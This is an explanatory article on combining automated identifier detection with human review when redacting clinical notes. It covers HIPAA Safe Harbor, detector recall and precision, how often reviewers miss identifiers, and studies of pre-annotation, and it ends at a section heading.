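# Human review of automated identifier detection in text redaction

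## How machine detection and human review fit together

Redacting a document means removing or covering the details that identify people before sharing it. Hospitals redact clinical notes for research, courts redact filings, and public agencies redact the records they release. Redaction is one form of de-identification, which means changing records so that they no longer identify anyone, and can also involve replacing real details with invented ones. Reading every page by hand is slow and expensive, so many organisations have software make the first pass and people check the result. How many identifying details get through depends on what the software misses and what the reviewers then catch.

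An *identifier* is a piece of text that reveals, or helps to reveal, who a person is. The *detector* is the software that marks suspected identifiers, and each mark is a *flag*. The detector can fail to flag an identifier, which is a *miss*, or flag ordinary text, which is a *false flag*.

### One note from raw text to release

Take an invented clinical note:

> Ellen Parkinson (MRN 4471902), 67, retired harbour pilot, came to NRH on 14 March 2025 after a fall. Foley catheter placed. Parkinson stable overnight. Daughter Tess (pager 4417) will collect her.

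MRN stands for medical record number, and NRH is the staff's abbreviation for their hospital. Suppose hospital policy requires staff to remove seven things here: the full name, the record number, the abbreviation, the date, the surname on its own, the daughter's name and her pager number.

The detector goes first. It flags "Ellen Parkinson", the record number, the date, the second "Parkinson" and "Foley", which is a kind of catheter. It leaves "NRH", "Tess" and "4417" unmarked. The text itself has not changed yet, so a reviewer can inspect the flags against the original. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford engine that stores the flags separately for this purpose before it alters anything.

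The reviewer opens the note with five stretches highlighted. She removes the flag on "Foley". She hesitates over the second "Parkinson" because the sentence could also be about the disease, but correctly keeps the flag. Then she reads the unhighlighted text. She marks "Tess" and the pager number next to it but misses "NRH", an abbreviation she types every day.

The software then redacts or replaces each marked identifier. Redaction leaves a blank or a label such as "[PATIENT]". Replacement puts in an invented name, which some institutions prefer partly because it can hide a missed real name among the invented ones. Replacement also keeps more of the record usable. For example, the Stanford engine shifts all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, so the gap between two visits stays correct.

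If "Foley" had still been flagged at this step, the note might now mention a "Hendricks catheter", and a reader with only the finished text could not tell that anything was wrong. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, tested a de-identification system for Greek hospital notes and found that it had altered 190 of 6,747 clinical details it should have left alone. Drug names and eponyms (medical terms built on a surname) made up three quarters of the altered details. Reviewers therefore need to see the original text, whether they work before or after replacement.

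The last step is approval. In the Morpheus workflow, a second, independent program scans the outgoing text for anything shaped like an identifier, and any text it flags must wait for a person to review it. Rorris and colleagues ran 500 synthetic discharge notes through the system, and 271 identifiers survived whole or in part, across 210 of the notes. The final scan flagged only two of them. A person who opened only the flagged notes would have had little chance to stop the other 269. Most of the surviving identifiers were comparatively harmless, since 199 concerned the hospital, mainly its letterhead, and no patient's own complete name or number survived. The study did not measure human review. Still, reviewing only the documents that software flags is a far weaker safeguard than reviewing every document.

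### What counts as an identifier

A *direct identifier*, such as a name or record number, points to a person by itself. An *indirect identifier*, or quasi-identifier, is harmless alone but can reveal a person, or a private fact about them, when combined with other details. *Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (Yogarajan, Pfahringer and Mayo, 2019) gives age, gender, race and zip code as examples. These don't name the patient, but someone can match them against outside data. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney using discharge data from Washington State. The data omitted names and addresses but showed where each patient was treated, for what and by which doctor. Sweeney compared the data with news stories that named 81 patients, and for 35 of them found the one record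 that matched.

In the invented note, "retired harbour pilot" is the detail to worry about. A small port may have had only one or two.

US law provides a concrete list of identifiers. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs health records, but it stops applying once a record no longer identifies the patient. The rule's text in the government's online code, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives two ways to meet that condition.

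The first is *expert determination*. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge determines that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or together with other reasonably available information, and documents the supporting analysis.

The second is *Safe Harbor*, under which the hospital removes 18 types of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

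1. names
2. places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a zip code may stay if that area holds more than 20,000 people)
3. dates other than the year, and ages over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. social security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan beneficiary numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
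13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. internet protocol addresses
16. biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints
17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. This condition matters for the harbour pilot because occupations are not on the list. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives a similar example. A hospital that knows a record describes a "former president of the State University" cannot de-identify it by removing only the listed items. The guidance also confirms that Safe Harbor covers free text as well as database fields, that clinicians' names need not be removed, and that either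 method leaves a very small risk of identification.

Ellen Parkinson's age can stay under Safe Harbor, and so can "2025". Whether "NRH" can stay is disputed. Palacios and colleagues treat hospital abbreviations as identifiers under item 18, while Rorris and colleagues hold that Safe Harbor does not require removing the hospital's name. The federal guidance's examples for item 18 mostly concern things that single out one patient, such as a clinical trial record number, which favours the narrower reading, but a hospital's name usually reveals a town. An organisation has to settle such questions before it counts errors, because an unmarked "NRH" is a miss only if its policy treats hospital abbreviations as identifiers.

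### How detectors work

Rule-based detectors match patterns and look words up in lists. Patterns catch identifiers with a fixed format, such as email addresses or dates written in figures, and lists of surnames or towns catch some of the rest. Pattern matching cannot establish that "Tess" is someone's daughter.

Trained detectors, or taggers, are neural networks that have learned from notes in which people had already marked the identifiers. They use context to label each word, so they can recognise a name that isn't on any list. Their training biases them towards the hospitals that supplied the notes.

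Language-model detectors use a general text model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with written instructions and perhaps some examples. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) sends the note in 2,000-character chunks to a model on the hospital's own computer, which returns a list of suspected identifiers. Ordinary code then finds each item in the note and discards any text the model made up. Palacios and colleagues instead had their model return the whole note with identifiers replaced by placeholders.

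Many systems combine these methods and keep every flag that any of them produces. On one set of intensive-care nursing notes, Burkin found that patterns alone caught 25.7% of the identifiers, a clinical tagger 87.0% and the language model 95.6%. The tagger and the language model together caught 98.7%, because each caught identifiers that the other missed. For example, the tagger caught 19 of the 23 place names that the language model had missed. But over 40% of the combined flags were false.

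### What current detectors miss

A detector's *recall* is the share of true identifiers that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. In the invented note, the detector found four of the seven identifiers, so its recall was 57%. Four of its five flags were correct, so its precision was 80%.

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals. The table lists some recent results.

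| Study and text | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin, US nursing notes | deid (rules, with lists built for these notes) | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| | Stanford/Penn (trained tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| | Language model, tagger and patterns | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Palacios and colleagues, US children's cancer notes | Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| | OpenMed (trained tagger) | 80.1% | 69.4% |
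| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (language model) | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Posada and colleagues, Stanford notes | TIDE 2.0 (tagger and patterns) | 88% | 88% |
| The same study, notes from another institution | TIDE 2.0 | 77% | 87% |
| Kuo and colleagues, UK hospital records | Microsoft Azure service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| | GPT-4, early 2024 version | 92.4% | 87.4% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies count detections differently. Burkin counts an identifier as found if a flag touches any part of it, while Posada and colleagues require a flag of the right category that covers most of it. The choice of measure strongly affects how well an engine appears to perform. When measured by characters, regardless of category, Posada and colleagues' engine covered 99% of identifying text at Stanford and 95% at the other institution.

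Recall drops between institutions under either count, and reviewers can use the pattern of the drop to decide where to look. Outside its home institution, the recall of the tagger in TIDE 2.0 fell from 79% to 39% for hospital names, from 85% to 56% for phone numbers and from 90% to 64% for record numbers and other IDs. Posada and colleagues suspect that local vocabulary and formats caused the drop, though they did not examine the individual misses. Palacios and colleagues examined 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed and found that 61 were local in this sense, mostly abbreviations for the hospital and names of its buildings. When they named such categories in the instructions, the 61 misses fell to 13. They had based the new instructions on errors in the same notes, so the gain might be smaller on new notes.

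In that study, the language models flagged 414 items that were not in the human answer key, and the scoring counted them all as false flags. An expert examined 49 instances and found that all were true identifiers. The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the largest discrepancies. The model's recall on those notes under its original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, because it had also missed many of the newly added identifiers. Those ten notes were the worst cases, so the size of the drop can't be generalized to the rest. But published recall only measures the share of the annotators' identifiers that the detector found, so it leaves out any that both overlooked.

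### The reviewer's two tasks

A reviewer checks whether each flagged passage is an identifier and searches the unflagged text for identifiers the software missed. Reviewers do both on the same screen, often within the same minute, but the tasks are different. Judging a flag is a yes-or-no decision about a marked spot, while searching requires the reviewer to keep looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

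Reviewers seem to have more trouble noticing identifiers than judging whether a word is one. Kuo and colleagues report that when the two clinicians who annotated the British records disagreed, it was always because one of them had not noticed a word. Once someone pointed it out, they always agreed on whether it was an identifier. Judging can still be hard, and the federal guidance gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio depending on the context.

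The two errors also do different kinds of harm. A miss that survives review discloses something about a patient, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been released. A false flag that survives removes text that identifies no one. The loss is often small. The stack with 54.3% precision in Burkin's test removed only 0.57% of the non-identifying text, because identifiers are rare and even many false flags cover few words. But *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) points out that a false flag can delete a medication, a diagnosis or a test result, and that standard scores count this the same as deleting "the". False flags also take up reviewers' time. A program could reach 100% recall by deleting the whole document, so recall should not be the only target.

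Researchers often combine the two measures into one score, *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the invented note, F1 is 0.67. The score gives recall and precision equal weight, although missed identifiers and false alarms do very different amounts of harm. In the British study, a version of the tool AnonCAT adapted to the hospitals' records had an F1 of 0.910 and GPT-4 had 0.898, but AnonCAT missed 15.0% of the identifying words and GPT-4 missed 7.6%. A hospital that chose by F1 would have picked the tool that leaves about twice as many identifiers for its reviewers to find. Posada and colleagues recommend reporting recall and precision as a pair, which seems right.

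### Recall after review

What matters for privacy is how much the detector and the reviewer find between them. Three numbers determine it:

- *r*, the detector's recall
- *w*, the *wrongful removal rate*: the share of the detector's correct flags that the reviewer wrongly removes
- *c*, the *catch rate*: the share of the detector's misses that the reviewer finds

Of all identifiers, the detector flags a share r, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − w of those flags in place. The detector misses a share 1 − r, and the reviewer catches a fraction c of those. Adding the two gives

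**final recall = r(1 − w) + (1 − r)c**

Suppose the detector finds 98% of identifiers (r = 0.98), and the reviewer never removes a correct flag (w = 0) and catches half of the misses (c = 0.5). Final recall is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. In a collection with 10,000 identifiers, the detector misses 200, the reviewer finds 100 of them, and 100 *residual identifiers* stay in the text.

Review raises recall only if the share of identifiers it adds, (1 − r)c, is larger than the share it wrongly removes, rw. With the same detector and catch rate, a reviewer who wrongly removed one in every 98 correct flags would cancel the whole gain of one percentage point. As the detector improves, the rate of wrong removals matters more relative to the catch rate, because there are more correct flags to remove and fewer misses to find.

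A second review can do harm by removing correct findings. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, precision rose by 3.3 points, but recall fell by 24.6 points to 71.1%, which implies a wrongful removal rate (w) of about 26%. Because the reviewer was a machine, this result is not evidence of how human reviewers would perform.

The formula counts every identifier equally, so a full name counts the same as a stray street name. It also treats c as a single average, although some misses are easier to see than others. In the invented note, the reviewer caught two of the three identifiers the detector missed, so final recall was 4/7 + 3/7 × 2/3 = 6/7. The remaining identifier was an abbreviation that both she and the detector missed.

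Working alongside a detector that is usually right can change a person's w and c. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less closely than the task requires because it usually works. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of one's own search and judgement.

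## How many identifiers people find without machine help

To tell whether a detector makes reviewers better or worse at finding identifiers, an organisation needs to know how many identifiers people find in text without flags. The figures usually cited are 81% for one reader and 94% for two. Both come from a single experiment on nursing notes, published in 2004. Most later studies found higher rates for single readers, between 90% and 99%.

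### Where the 81% comes from

The figures come from a test of 11 junior hospital doctors, reported in *Computer-Assisted De-identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database* (Douglass, Clifford and colleagues, 2004). The team needed to remove identifiers from the nursing notes in MIMIC II, a research database of intensive-care records, before release. Writers usually credit the figures to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008), which repeats them in a table.

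The doctors read the notes on a tablet and tapped every word they thought was an identifier. Three doctors read each note independently. The team paid them $50 an hour, plus a $200 bonus for the best performer in each group of six. A doctor read about 80,000 words in a four-to-five-hour session, or roughly 300 words a minute including breaks.

Another clinician made the answer key by reviewing everything the three readers had marked and deciding which marks were correct. The team then ran a simple rule-based program over the same notes, and a clinician checked what it added. Single readers found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers in this key, with an average of 81%. They rarely marked anything wrongly (precision was 98%). The combined marks of two readers covered 94% on average, and those of three covered 98%. Adding a fourth reader on part of the notes did not help.

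The 94% counts an identifier as found if either reader marked it. Neamatullah's abstract calls this "a consensus of two human de-identifiers", which suggests that both readers had to mark it. If two readers each find 81% and together find 94%, then both of them marked only about 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.94 = 68%. An office that redacted only what two reviewers agreed on would therefore catch fewer identifiers than it would with one reviewer. The software vendor John Snow Labs still presents 0.94 as a "two-annotator consensus" and credits the results to 14 clinicians. That number probably comes from a separate test in the 2008 paper, in which 14 reviewers looked for remaining identifiers in notes that software had already de-identified.

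The notes were also unusual. Neamatullah and colleagues counted 0.64 identifiers per note, or about one in every 190 words, before they added some harder cases. Only 2% of those identifiers were patients' names, while a third were clinicians' names, which Safe Harbor does not require removing. Neither paper breaks down the readers' misses by type, so the 19% they missed may include few or many patients' names.

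### Later measurements of one reader

*Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* (Deleger, Molnar and colleagues, 2012) compared two people who were new to the project with two trained taggers on the same 350 notes from an American children's hospital. The people found 92.15% and 94.55% of the identifiers. Both taggers scored between the two people on recall, with 92.91% for the tagger with the best F1 and 93.66% for the other.

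This comparison somewhat favours the machines. Both taggers were trained on notes labelled by the same two annotators who made the answer key, so they may have learned how that pair handled unclear cases. The scoring also required the right category and boundaries. A reader who marked a town as a surname got no credit, although redaction would still have removed the town. The two readers' recall for redaction was therefore probably a little higher than the published figures.

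Other studies report similar or better results. In *Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives* (2006), reviewers working alone found an average of 95.9% of identifiers and took 87 seconds a note, though they had search-and-replace tools. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021), two annotators independently reviewed 700 Australian pathology reports. The less experienced one found 94.1% and the other 97.9%. In *Is the Juice Worth the Squeeze?* (Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues, 2016), four annotators who read 100 family-practice notes found between 90% and 98%.

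The highest figure comes from the British records that Kuo and colleagues used to test software. They report that a single clinician found 98.6% of the identifying words a senior colleague had marked. The senior colleague had marked 96.7% of the words the first clinician marked. Because their disagreements were all oversights, the senior clinician had missed more identifying words than the first clinician had.

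| Study | Identifiers per document | Recall of one reader | Who made the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues | 0.6 | 81% (63–94%) | Three readers, an adjudicator and a program |
| *Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives* | 7.9 | 95.9% | Two readers and a further review |
| Deleger and colleagues | 8.8 | 92.2%, 94.6% | Two other readers and their supervisor |
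| Carrell and colleagues | – | 90–98% | The same four readers |
| Jonnagaddala and colleagues | 18 | 94.1%, 97.9% | The same two readers |
| Kuo and colleagues | 4.8 (in words) | 98.6% | One colleague |

Recall was lowest in the notes where identifiers were rarest. The studies in the table differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but an organisation whose documents contain few identifiers should hesitate before assuming that people will find 95% of them.

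### What extra readers add

In the family-practice notes, two readers together found 99% of identifiers, and three found between 99.8% and 100%. Carrell and colleagues put the median cost per identifier at $0.71 for a single reader and $377 for identifiers that only a fourth reader found. The fourth reader has to read every page and finds almost nothing new. They conclude that a second reader is clearly worth the money and that the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly after that. Whether $377 is too much depends on how much harm a leaked identifier would do, which is presumably more in a public release than in a copy given to researchers under contract.

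A larger pool of readers did much worse in a 2014 study. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, South, Mowery and colleagues had seven people annotate the same 350 sample medical documents as training for an experiment. Recall was 66% with one reader and 92% with all seven combined. Precision fell from 82% to 61% because the combined set included everyone's false marks.

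F1 was 0.73 with one reader, peaked at 0.79 with two, and was back at 0.73 with seven. South and colleagues single out two readers as the best-performing number. F1 is a doubtful way to choose the number of readers for redaction, since one reader missed 34% of the items and seven missed 8%, with the same F1.

All of these percentages reflect more than how well people find identifiers. More than a quarter of the answer key consisted of medical terms such as "Foley catheter", which identify nobody but which the readers had to label as a separate class. The readers were also still learning the rules, and they had a tool that searched for further copies of a word they had just marked. After training, in the unaided half of the main experiment, the same seven readers found 82% of all items and 94% of the names of patients, relatives, clinicians and other people.

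It is faster to have the second reader check the first reader's marks. Jonnagaddala and colleagues tried this on another 700 reports and recommend it as the best balance of time and quality. The second annotator took 4.5 hours, against 19.55 hours when reading a similar set from scratch. At 23 seconds for a report of about 730 words and symbols, this annotator must have spent most of the time on the marks and little on the text between them. The checked version's near-perfect match with the final answer key is weak evidence of quality, because the key was essentially that version after the two annotators had discussed it. No third person read the reports independently to look for identifiers both had missed.

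### Whether readers miss things independently

Suppose every reader finds a share *r* of the identifiers, and that one reader's misses have nothing to do with another's. Then the chance that all of *k* readers miss a given identifier is (1 − r) multiplied by itself k times, and their combined recall is

**1 − (1 − r)^k**

Two of the studies reported enough to test this.

| Study | One reader | Readers combined | Predicted recall | Observed recall |
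|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues | 81% | 2 | 96.4% | 94% |
| | 81% | 3 | 99.3% | 98% |
| South and colleagues, training phase | 66% | 7 | 99.95% | 92% |

The gaps look larger when measured by the identifiers left in the text. If the three readers of the nursing notes had missed identifiers independently of one another, they would have left 0.7% of them, but they left about 2%. In South and colleagues' training documents, seven independent readers would have left one of every 2,000 items, while the actual seven left 160.

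Differences in skill between readers cannot explain this. If readers miss identifiers independently, two readers of unequal skill should miss fewer together than two equally skilled readers with the same average. Two readers who each find 81% of identifiers would together miss 3.6%, while a pair who find 68% and 94% would miss 1.9%.

The likely reason is that readers tend to miss the same identifiers, perhaps because these look like ordinary words or clinical values. In the nursing notes, the second reader found 81% of identifiers overall but only about 68% of those the first had missed. In South and colleagues' training documents, each added reader found on average only about a fifth of the identifiers that remained.

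The second result probably exaggerates the effect. South and colleagues gave credit only when a reader chose the right category, so an item that all seven readers noticed but miscategorized would count as a miss they all shared. Douglass and colleagues' readers only had to tap the word, so the smaller gap in their data is better evidence that readers overlook the same identifiers.

Using a reviewer's unaided recall, say 95%, as the catch rate, c, assumes that the identifiers the detector misses are no harder for a person to find than any others. The assumption fails between two people, because the identifiers one person misses are harder than others for the second person to find. A program works differently from a person, so it may share fewer misses with the reviewer than another person would, but an organisation would have to measure that on its own documents.

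### The identifiers people miss most

Deleger and colleagues and South and colleagues both report recall by type for people working without flags.

| Type of identifier | Deleger, first reader | Deleger, second reader | South, unaided readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and fax numbers | 98.4% | 98.4% | too few to judge |
| Dates | 97.8% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Names | 94.9% | 97.9% | 95% (patients), 94% (clinicians) |
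| Ages | 91.9% | 94.2% | 90% |
| Places | 93.6% | 83.0% | 88% (streets and cities), 80% (states and countries) |
| Hospitals and other organisations | 86.0% | 86.6% | 69% |
| ID numbers | 85.1% | 87.4% | 37% |
| Everything else | 65.6% | 81.3% | – |

People were good at finding patients' names and worse at finding organisations and ID numbers. South and colleagues' readers found only half of the names of people who weren't patients, relatives or clinicians, such as a patient's friend, but the documents contained just 15 such names.

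Some of the errors come from disagreement about the rules. In Deleger and colleagues' "everything else" category, between a third and a half of what the two readers marked was wrong according to the key, so they evidently had a different idea of what belonged there. Other errors concern where an identifier starts or ends. When South and colleagues counted partial overlaps as correct, recall for ID numbers rose from 37% to 54%. Clearer instructions could remove many such errors, but not plain oversights like those of the British clinicians.

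In *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning*, annotators working without machine flags found every ID number, birth date, phone number and address, and the identifiers they missed were all people's names. An ID number is easy to spot when it follows "MRN:" but probably much harder when it is a bare string of digits among laboratory values.

Hospital names and record numbers were also among the types that the tagger in TIDE 2.0 missed most often at a new institution. The human and machine results come from different hospitals, so the overlap is only suggestive. If it holds in general, reviewers are worst at finding some of the types that the detector misses most. These figures barely cover indirect identifiers such as the harbour pilot's occupation. The annotators of the Australian reports, for example, had a category for professions but never used it.

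### Answer keys made by people

Recall figures for people, like those for detectors, don't account for identifiers missing from the answer key. The effect is clearest in Carrell and colleagues' study, where the key was the four annotators' own marks, combined and checked. The four together would therefore have scored 100% no matter how many identifiers they all missed. The near-perfect score for teams of three shows only that the fourth annotator found few identifiers the other three had missed.

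Automated taggers sometimes find identifiers that people missed. When Deleger and colleagues reviewed their best tagger's errors on a set of notes with 3,845 known identifiers, they found that ten of its apparent false positives were real identifiers that both annotators had missed. Ten is a small number, but it excludes any identifiers that the tagger also missed.

Identifiers missing from the key make readers look better than they are. They also hide shared misses, because an identifier that everyone overlooked is never counted, so the departure from independence is probably larger than the calculation above shows. Neamatullah and colleagues regarded their key as almost perfect because a program had searched the notes after the three doctors, adding about 2%. But that program found only 85% of the identifiers in the key overall, and it may have done worse on the ones that all three doctors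 had overlooked. If it found half of those, another 2% was still missing from the key. In that case, the average doctor found about 79% of the identifiers, and three doctors together found 96%.

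## What changes when reviewers start from machine flags

*Pre-annotation* means giving reviewers a text that already carries the detector's flags. In experiments comparing it with reading from scratch, reviewers with flags took anywhere from 15% more time to about 60% less. They found roughly the same share of identifiers as reviewers without flags, and sometimes slightly more. The clearest harm came from a detector whose flags were mostly wrong, because reviewers left many of the wrong ones in place. The number an organisation most needs is the catch rate, which published figures rarely include, though some allow a rough estimate.

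### A detector that was mostly wrong

In South and colleagues' main experiment, seven trained annotators each worked through 15 batches of 35 sample medical documents, from a set of 1,535. Seven randomly chosen batches came with flags and the other eight did not. The flagged batches also came with the tool that searches for further copies of a word, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the flags from that of the tool. But the annotators used the tool for only 640 of their 17,643 marks, so the flags probably account for most of the difference between the two sets of batches.

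The flags came from BoB ("Best-of-Breed"), a detector that combines rules with a trained tagger. On notes from the US veterans' hospitals it was built for, BoB had found 92% of identifiers with 86% precision. South and colleagues used it on the sample documents without any adaptation, and its recall fell to 20%. That figure is a little unfair, since the answer key included medical terms such as "Foley catheter", which BoB was supposed to leave alone. It still found 78% of the dates. But 67% of its 8,181 flags were false, and nearly half of all its flags were medical terms that it had labelled as people or as healthcare units. (The paper also gives BoB's precision as 42%, which doesn't fit with 67% false flags. On either figure, most flags were wrong.)

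| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, exact match | 82% | 80% |
| Recall, counting partial overlaps | 84% | 84% |
| Precision, exact match | 91% | 81% |
| Agreement between annotators (F1) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Time per mark | 13.7 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

Precision fell the most. Among names of people who were not patients, relatives or clinicians, 80% of the marks were right when annotators worked without flags, and only 6% were right when they started from flags. The annotators deleted most of the false flags but overlooked different ones. They agreed with one another less than they did without flags, whereas they would have agreed more if they had simply accepted whatever BoB flagged.

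Recall for patients' names fell from 95% to 78% when annotators started from machine flags. Most of the drop disappears when partial overlaps count as correct (96% without flags, 91% with them), so the annotators were often leaving a flag that covered too much or too little of the name. In redaction, a flag on "Parkinson" alone leaves "Ellen" in the text. The remaining five-point drop is weaker evidence of harm, because names in the wrong category again counted as misses and the result with flags rests on only 32 observations. For healthcare units, which people often miss unaided, recall rose from 69% to 76%.

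The flags saved no time because the annotators had to delete some 5,500 false ones, about two for each of the roughly 2,700 correct marks that BoB saved them from making.

The experiment provides much less evidence about good detectors. With BoB's recall at 20% and final recall at 80%, the annotators must have caught about 75% of what BoB missed if they never removed a correct flag (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80). If they wrongly removed a quarter of the correct flags, they caught about 81%, close to their unaided recall. The published results don't show which happened. Reviewers also have no reason to trust unmarked text when a detector misses four items in five, but they may trust it when the detector finds 98%, and so overlook the rest. South and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too heavily on precise flags, and leave open how good a detector has to be before it helps.

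A smaller comparison also found no time saving from an unadapted detector. In *DeIDNER Corpus*, Syed, Al-Shukri and colleagues had two annotators mark the same 100 discharge notes from an Arkansas hospital. The annotator who started from the flags of Stanford NER, an off-the-shelf tagger, took 34.5 hours and marked 5,776 items. The one who worked from scratch took 30 hours and marked 5,603. Apart from web addresses, of which there were only three or four, the counts differed most, proportionally, for organisations (134 against 114) and places (130 against 113), which general-purpose taggers look for and people tend to miss. Syed and colleagues conclude that correcting the flags took extra time but turned up a few items the other annotator had missed. With only one person in each condition, though, the differences may come from the annotators rather than the flags.

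### Half the hours on Australian pathology reports

Jonnagaddala and colleagues found that starting from machine flags saved annotators a lot of work. They randomly divided 2,100 pathology reports into three sets of 700 and had the same two annotators work on all three. For one set, the second annotator checked the first one's marks. For another, both marked the reports independently, and for the third, both independently corrected a detector's flags. The annotators then met to settle their differences on each set.

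| Method | First annotator | Second annotator | Settling differences | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second checks first | 24.65 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 37.4 |
| Both read from scratch | 25.9 | 19.55 | 9.75 | 55.2 |
| Both correct flags | 10.8 | 7.2 | 9.75 | 27.75 |

Starting from machine flags cut the first annotator's time by 58% and the second's by 63%, compared with reading from scratch. The flags came from the rule-based program that Neamatullah and colleagues had built for American nursing notes, with Australian names and places added to its lists. The hours in the table exclude the time spent adapting the program, which the team assumed was minimal.

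The effect on quality is harder to judge. Jonnagaddala and colleagues measure agreement as the F1 score between two sets of marks. It was 0.956 when one annotator checked the other's marks and 0.934 when they worked independently. For the flagged reports they give 0.872 and 0.900, and the abstract describes pre-annotation as less reliable than having one annotator check the other. But those two scores compare the detector with each annotator, so they measure how much each annotator changed, not how well the annotators agreed with each other. Roughly 15 to 18% of each annotator's final marks did not exactly match any the detector had made. Those changes reflect the detector's errors, and if anything it is reassuring that the annotators corrected so many.

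Their other measure, the deviation score, is the F1 between each annotator's marks and the final answer key. It averaged 0.978 for checking, 0.966 for independent reading and 0.971 for correcting flags, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. But the key again came from the annotators' own marks, so it left out anything that both annotators missed. If pre-annotation makes people search less, it makes such shared oversights more likely, because both annotators start from the same flags, with the same gaps.

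The number of identifiers in each set is better evidence, since the team divided the reports at random. The final keys contained 18.5 identifiers per report with flags, 18.1 with independent reading and 18.3 with checking. A large loss would have shown up in these counts, but a loss of 2 or 3% might not have, because the number of identifiers varies a lot from report to report.

The annotators' pace is a reason to worry about a small loss. They got through about 330 and 430 words and symbols a minute when reading from scratch, including marking time, and about 820 and 1,230 with flags. Pathology reports are fairly formulaic, but someone working at 1,230 a minute is not reading every word.

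### Detectors that learn from the corrections

BoB, Stanford NER and the Australian program stayed the same throughout, but *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* describes DEFT, a web tool that uses reviewers' corrections to improve the detector. An annotator first marks notes by hand. After a set number of notes, such as 200, the software trains a tagger on them and uses it to flag more notes. The annotator corrects the flags, and the software retrains the tagger on all the notes finished so far. This repeats until the tagger reaches a target score, and then it processes the rest of the collection.

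The developers tested DEFT on notes from a hospital in Sydney. An experienced health-data analyst marked 400 notes to train the first tagger, then another 100 without flags, and finally 100 with flags. The unflagged notes took 98 minutes and the flagged ones 58, even though the flagged notes contained 41% more identifiers. The developers report an average saving of 43% over five pairs of rounds matched by length. Flags halved the time in the three pairs with the shortest notes but saved only 24% in the pair with the longest notes, where identifiers were further apart. This makes sense if flags mainly save the work of marking and leave much of the reading to do. The analyst always did the flagged notes second, so practice may explain some of the saving.

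Recall was 97.6% without flags and 98.9% with them, or about 17 misses versus 11. Chance could produce a difference that size, especially if several misses were the same name repeated. Two people made the answer key by reviewing the analyst's marks, so they may have missed some of the identifiers that the tagger and the analyst missed.

These figures allow an estimate of what share of misses a reviewer catches when the detector is fairly good. The tagger had found 93.5% of identifiers on a separate test sample. If it did equally well on the flagged notes, and the analyst removed no correct flags, the analyst caught about 83% of the identifiers the tagger missed. This estimate depends heavily on the tagger's assumed performance. If the tagger found 97% of identifiers in these notes, the estimate falls to 62%.

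Retraining on all 600 notes raised the tagger's recall to 95.3%. Recall rose from 81% to 97% for dates of birth and from 73% to 86% for phone numbers, though the two test samples contained different notes. Recall for addresses stayed at 50%, but the second sample contained only six addresses. The team then ran this tagger over 280,785 more notes, with about five identifiers each, and describes no human review of the output. At that recall, the tagger would have missed, mislabelled or only partly covered some 65,000 identifiers.

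Training on corrections also carries a risk that a test like this could not detect. When the tagger and the reviewer both miss an identifier, it enters the next training set as ordinary text, and the retrained tagger learns to leave similar ones unmarked. Over several cycles, the tagger could come to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the reviewer, which would make the two less useful as checks on each other. An organisation could reduce this risk by having someone mark part of each new training set without seeing the tagger's flags.

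A 2013 experiment with MIST, an open-source toolkit that uses the same kind of loop, followed the process for longer. Marking the first ten notes by hand took 33 minutes, and the tagger trained on them had an F1 of 0.89. After just over eight hours of annotation, the F1 was 0.95, and later rounds needed less time and fewer corrections. Every round after the first used flags, so the effect of better flags cannot be separated from the effect of practice. The tagger did worse on social work notes than on records of medical histories and examinations, probably because identifiers appear in more varied contexts in social work notes.

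Improving the flags doesn't always save time overall. Grouin and Névéol (2014) retrained a tagger between rounds of marking French clinical notes. According to Jonnagaddala and colleagues' summary, the flags seemed to raise quality but did not shorten the work.

### What happens when experimenters set the accuracy

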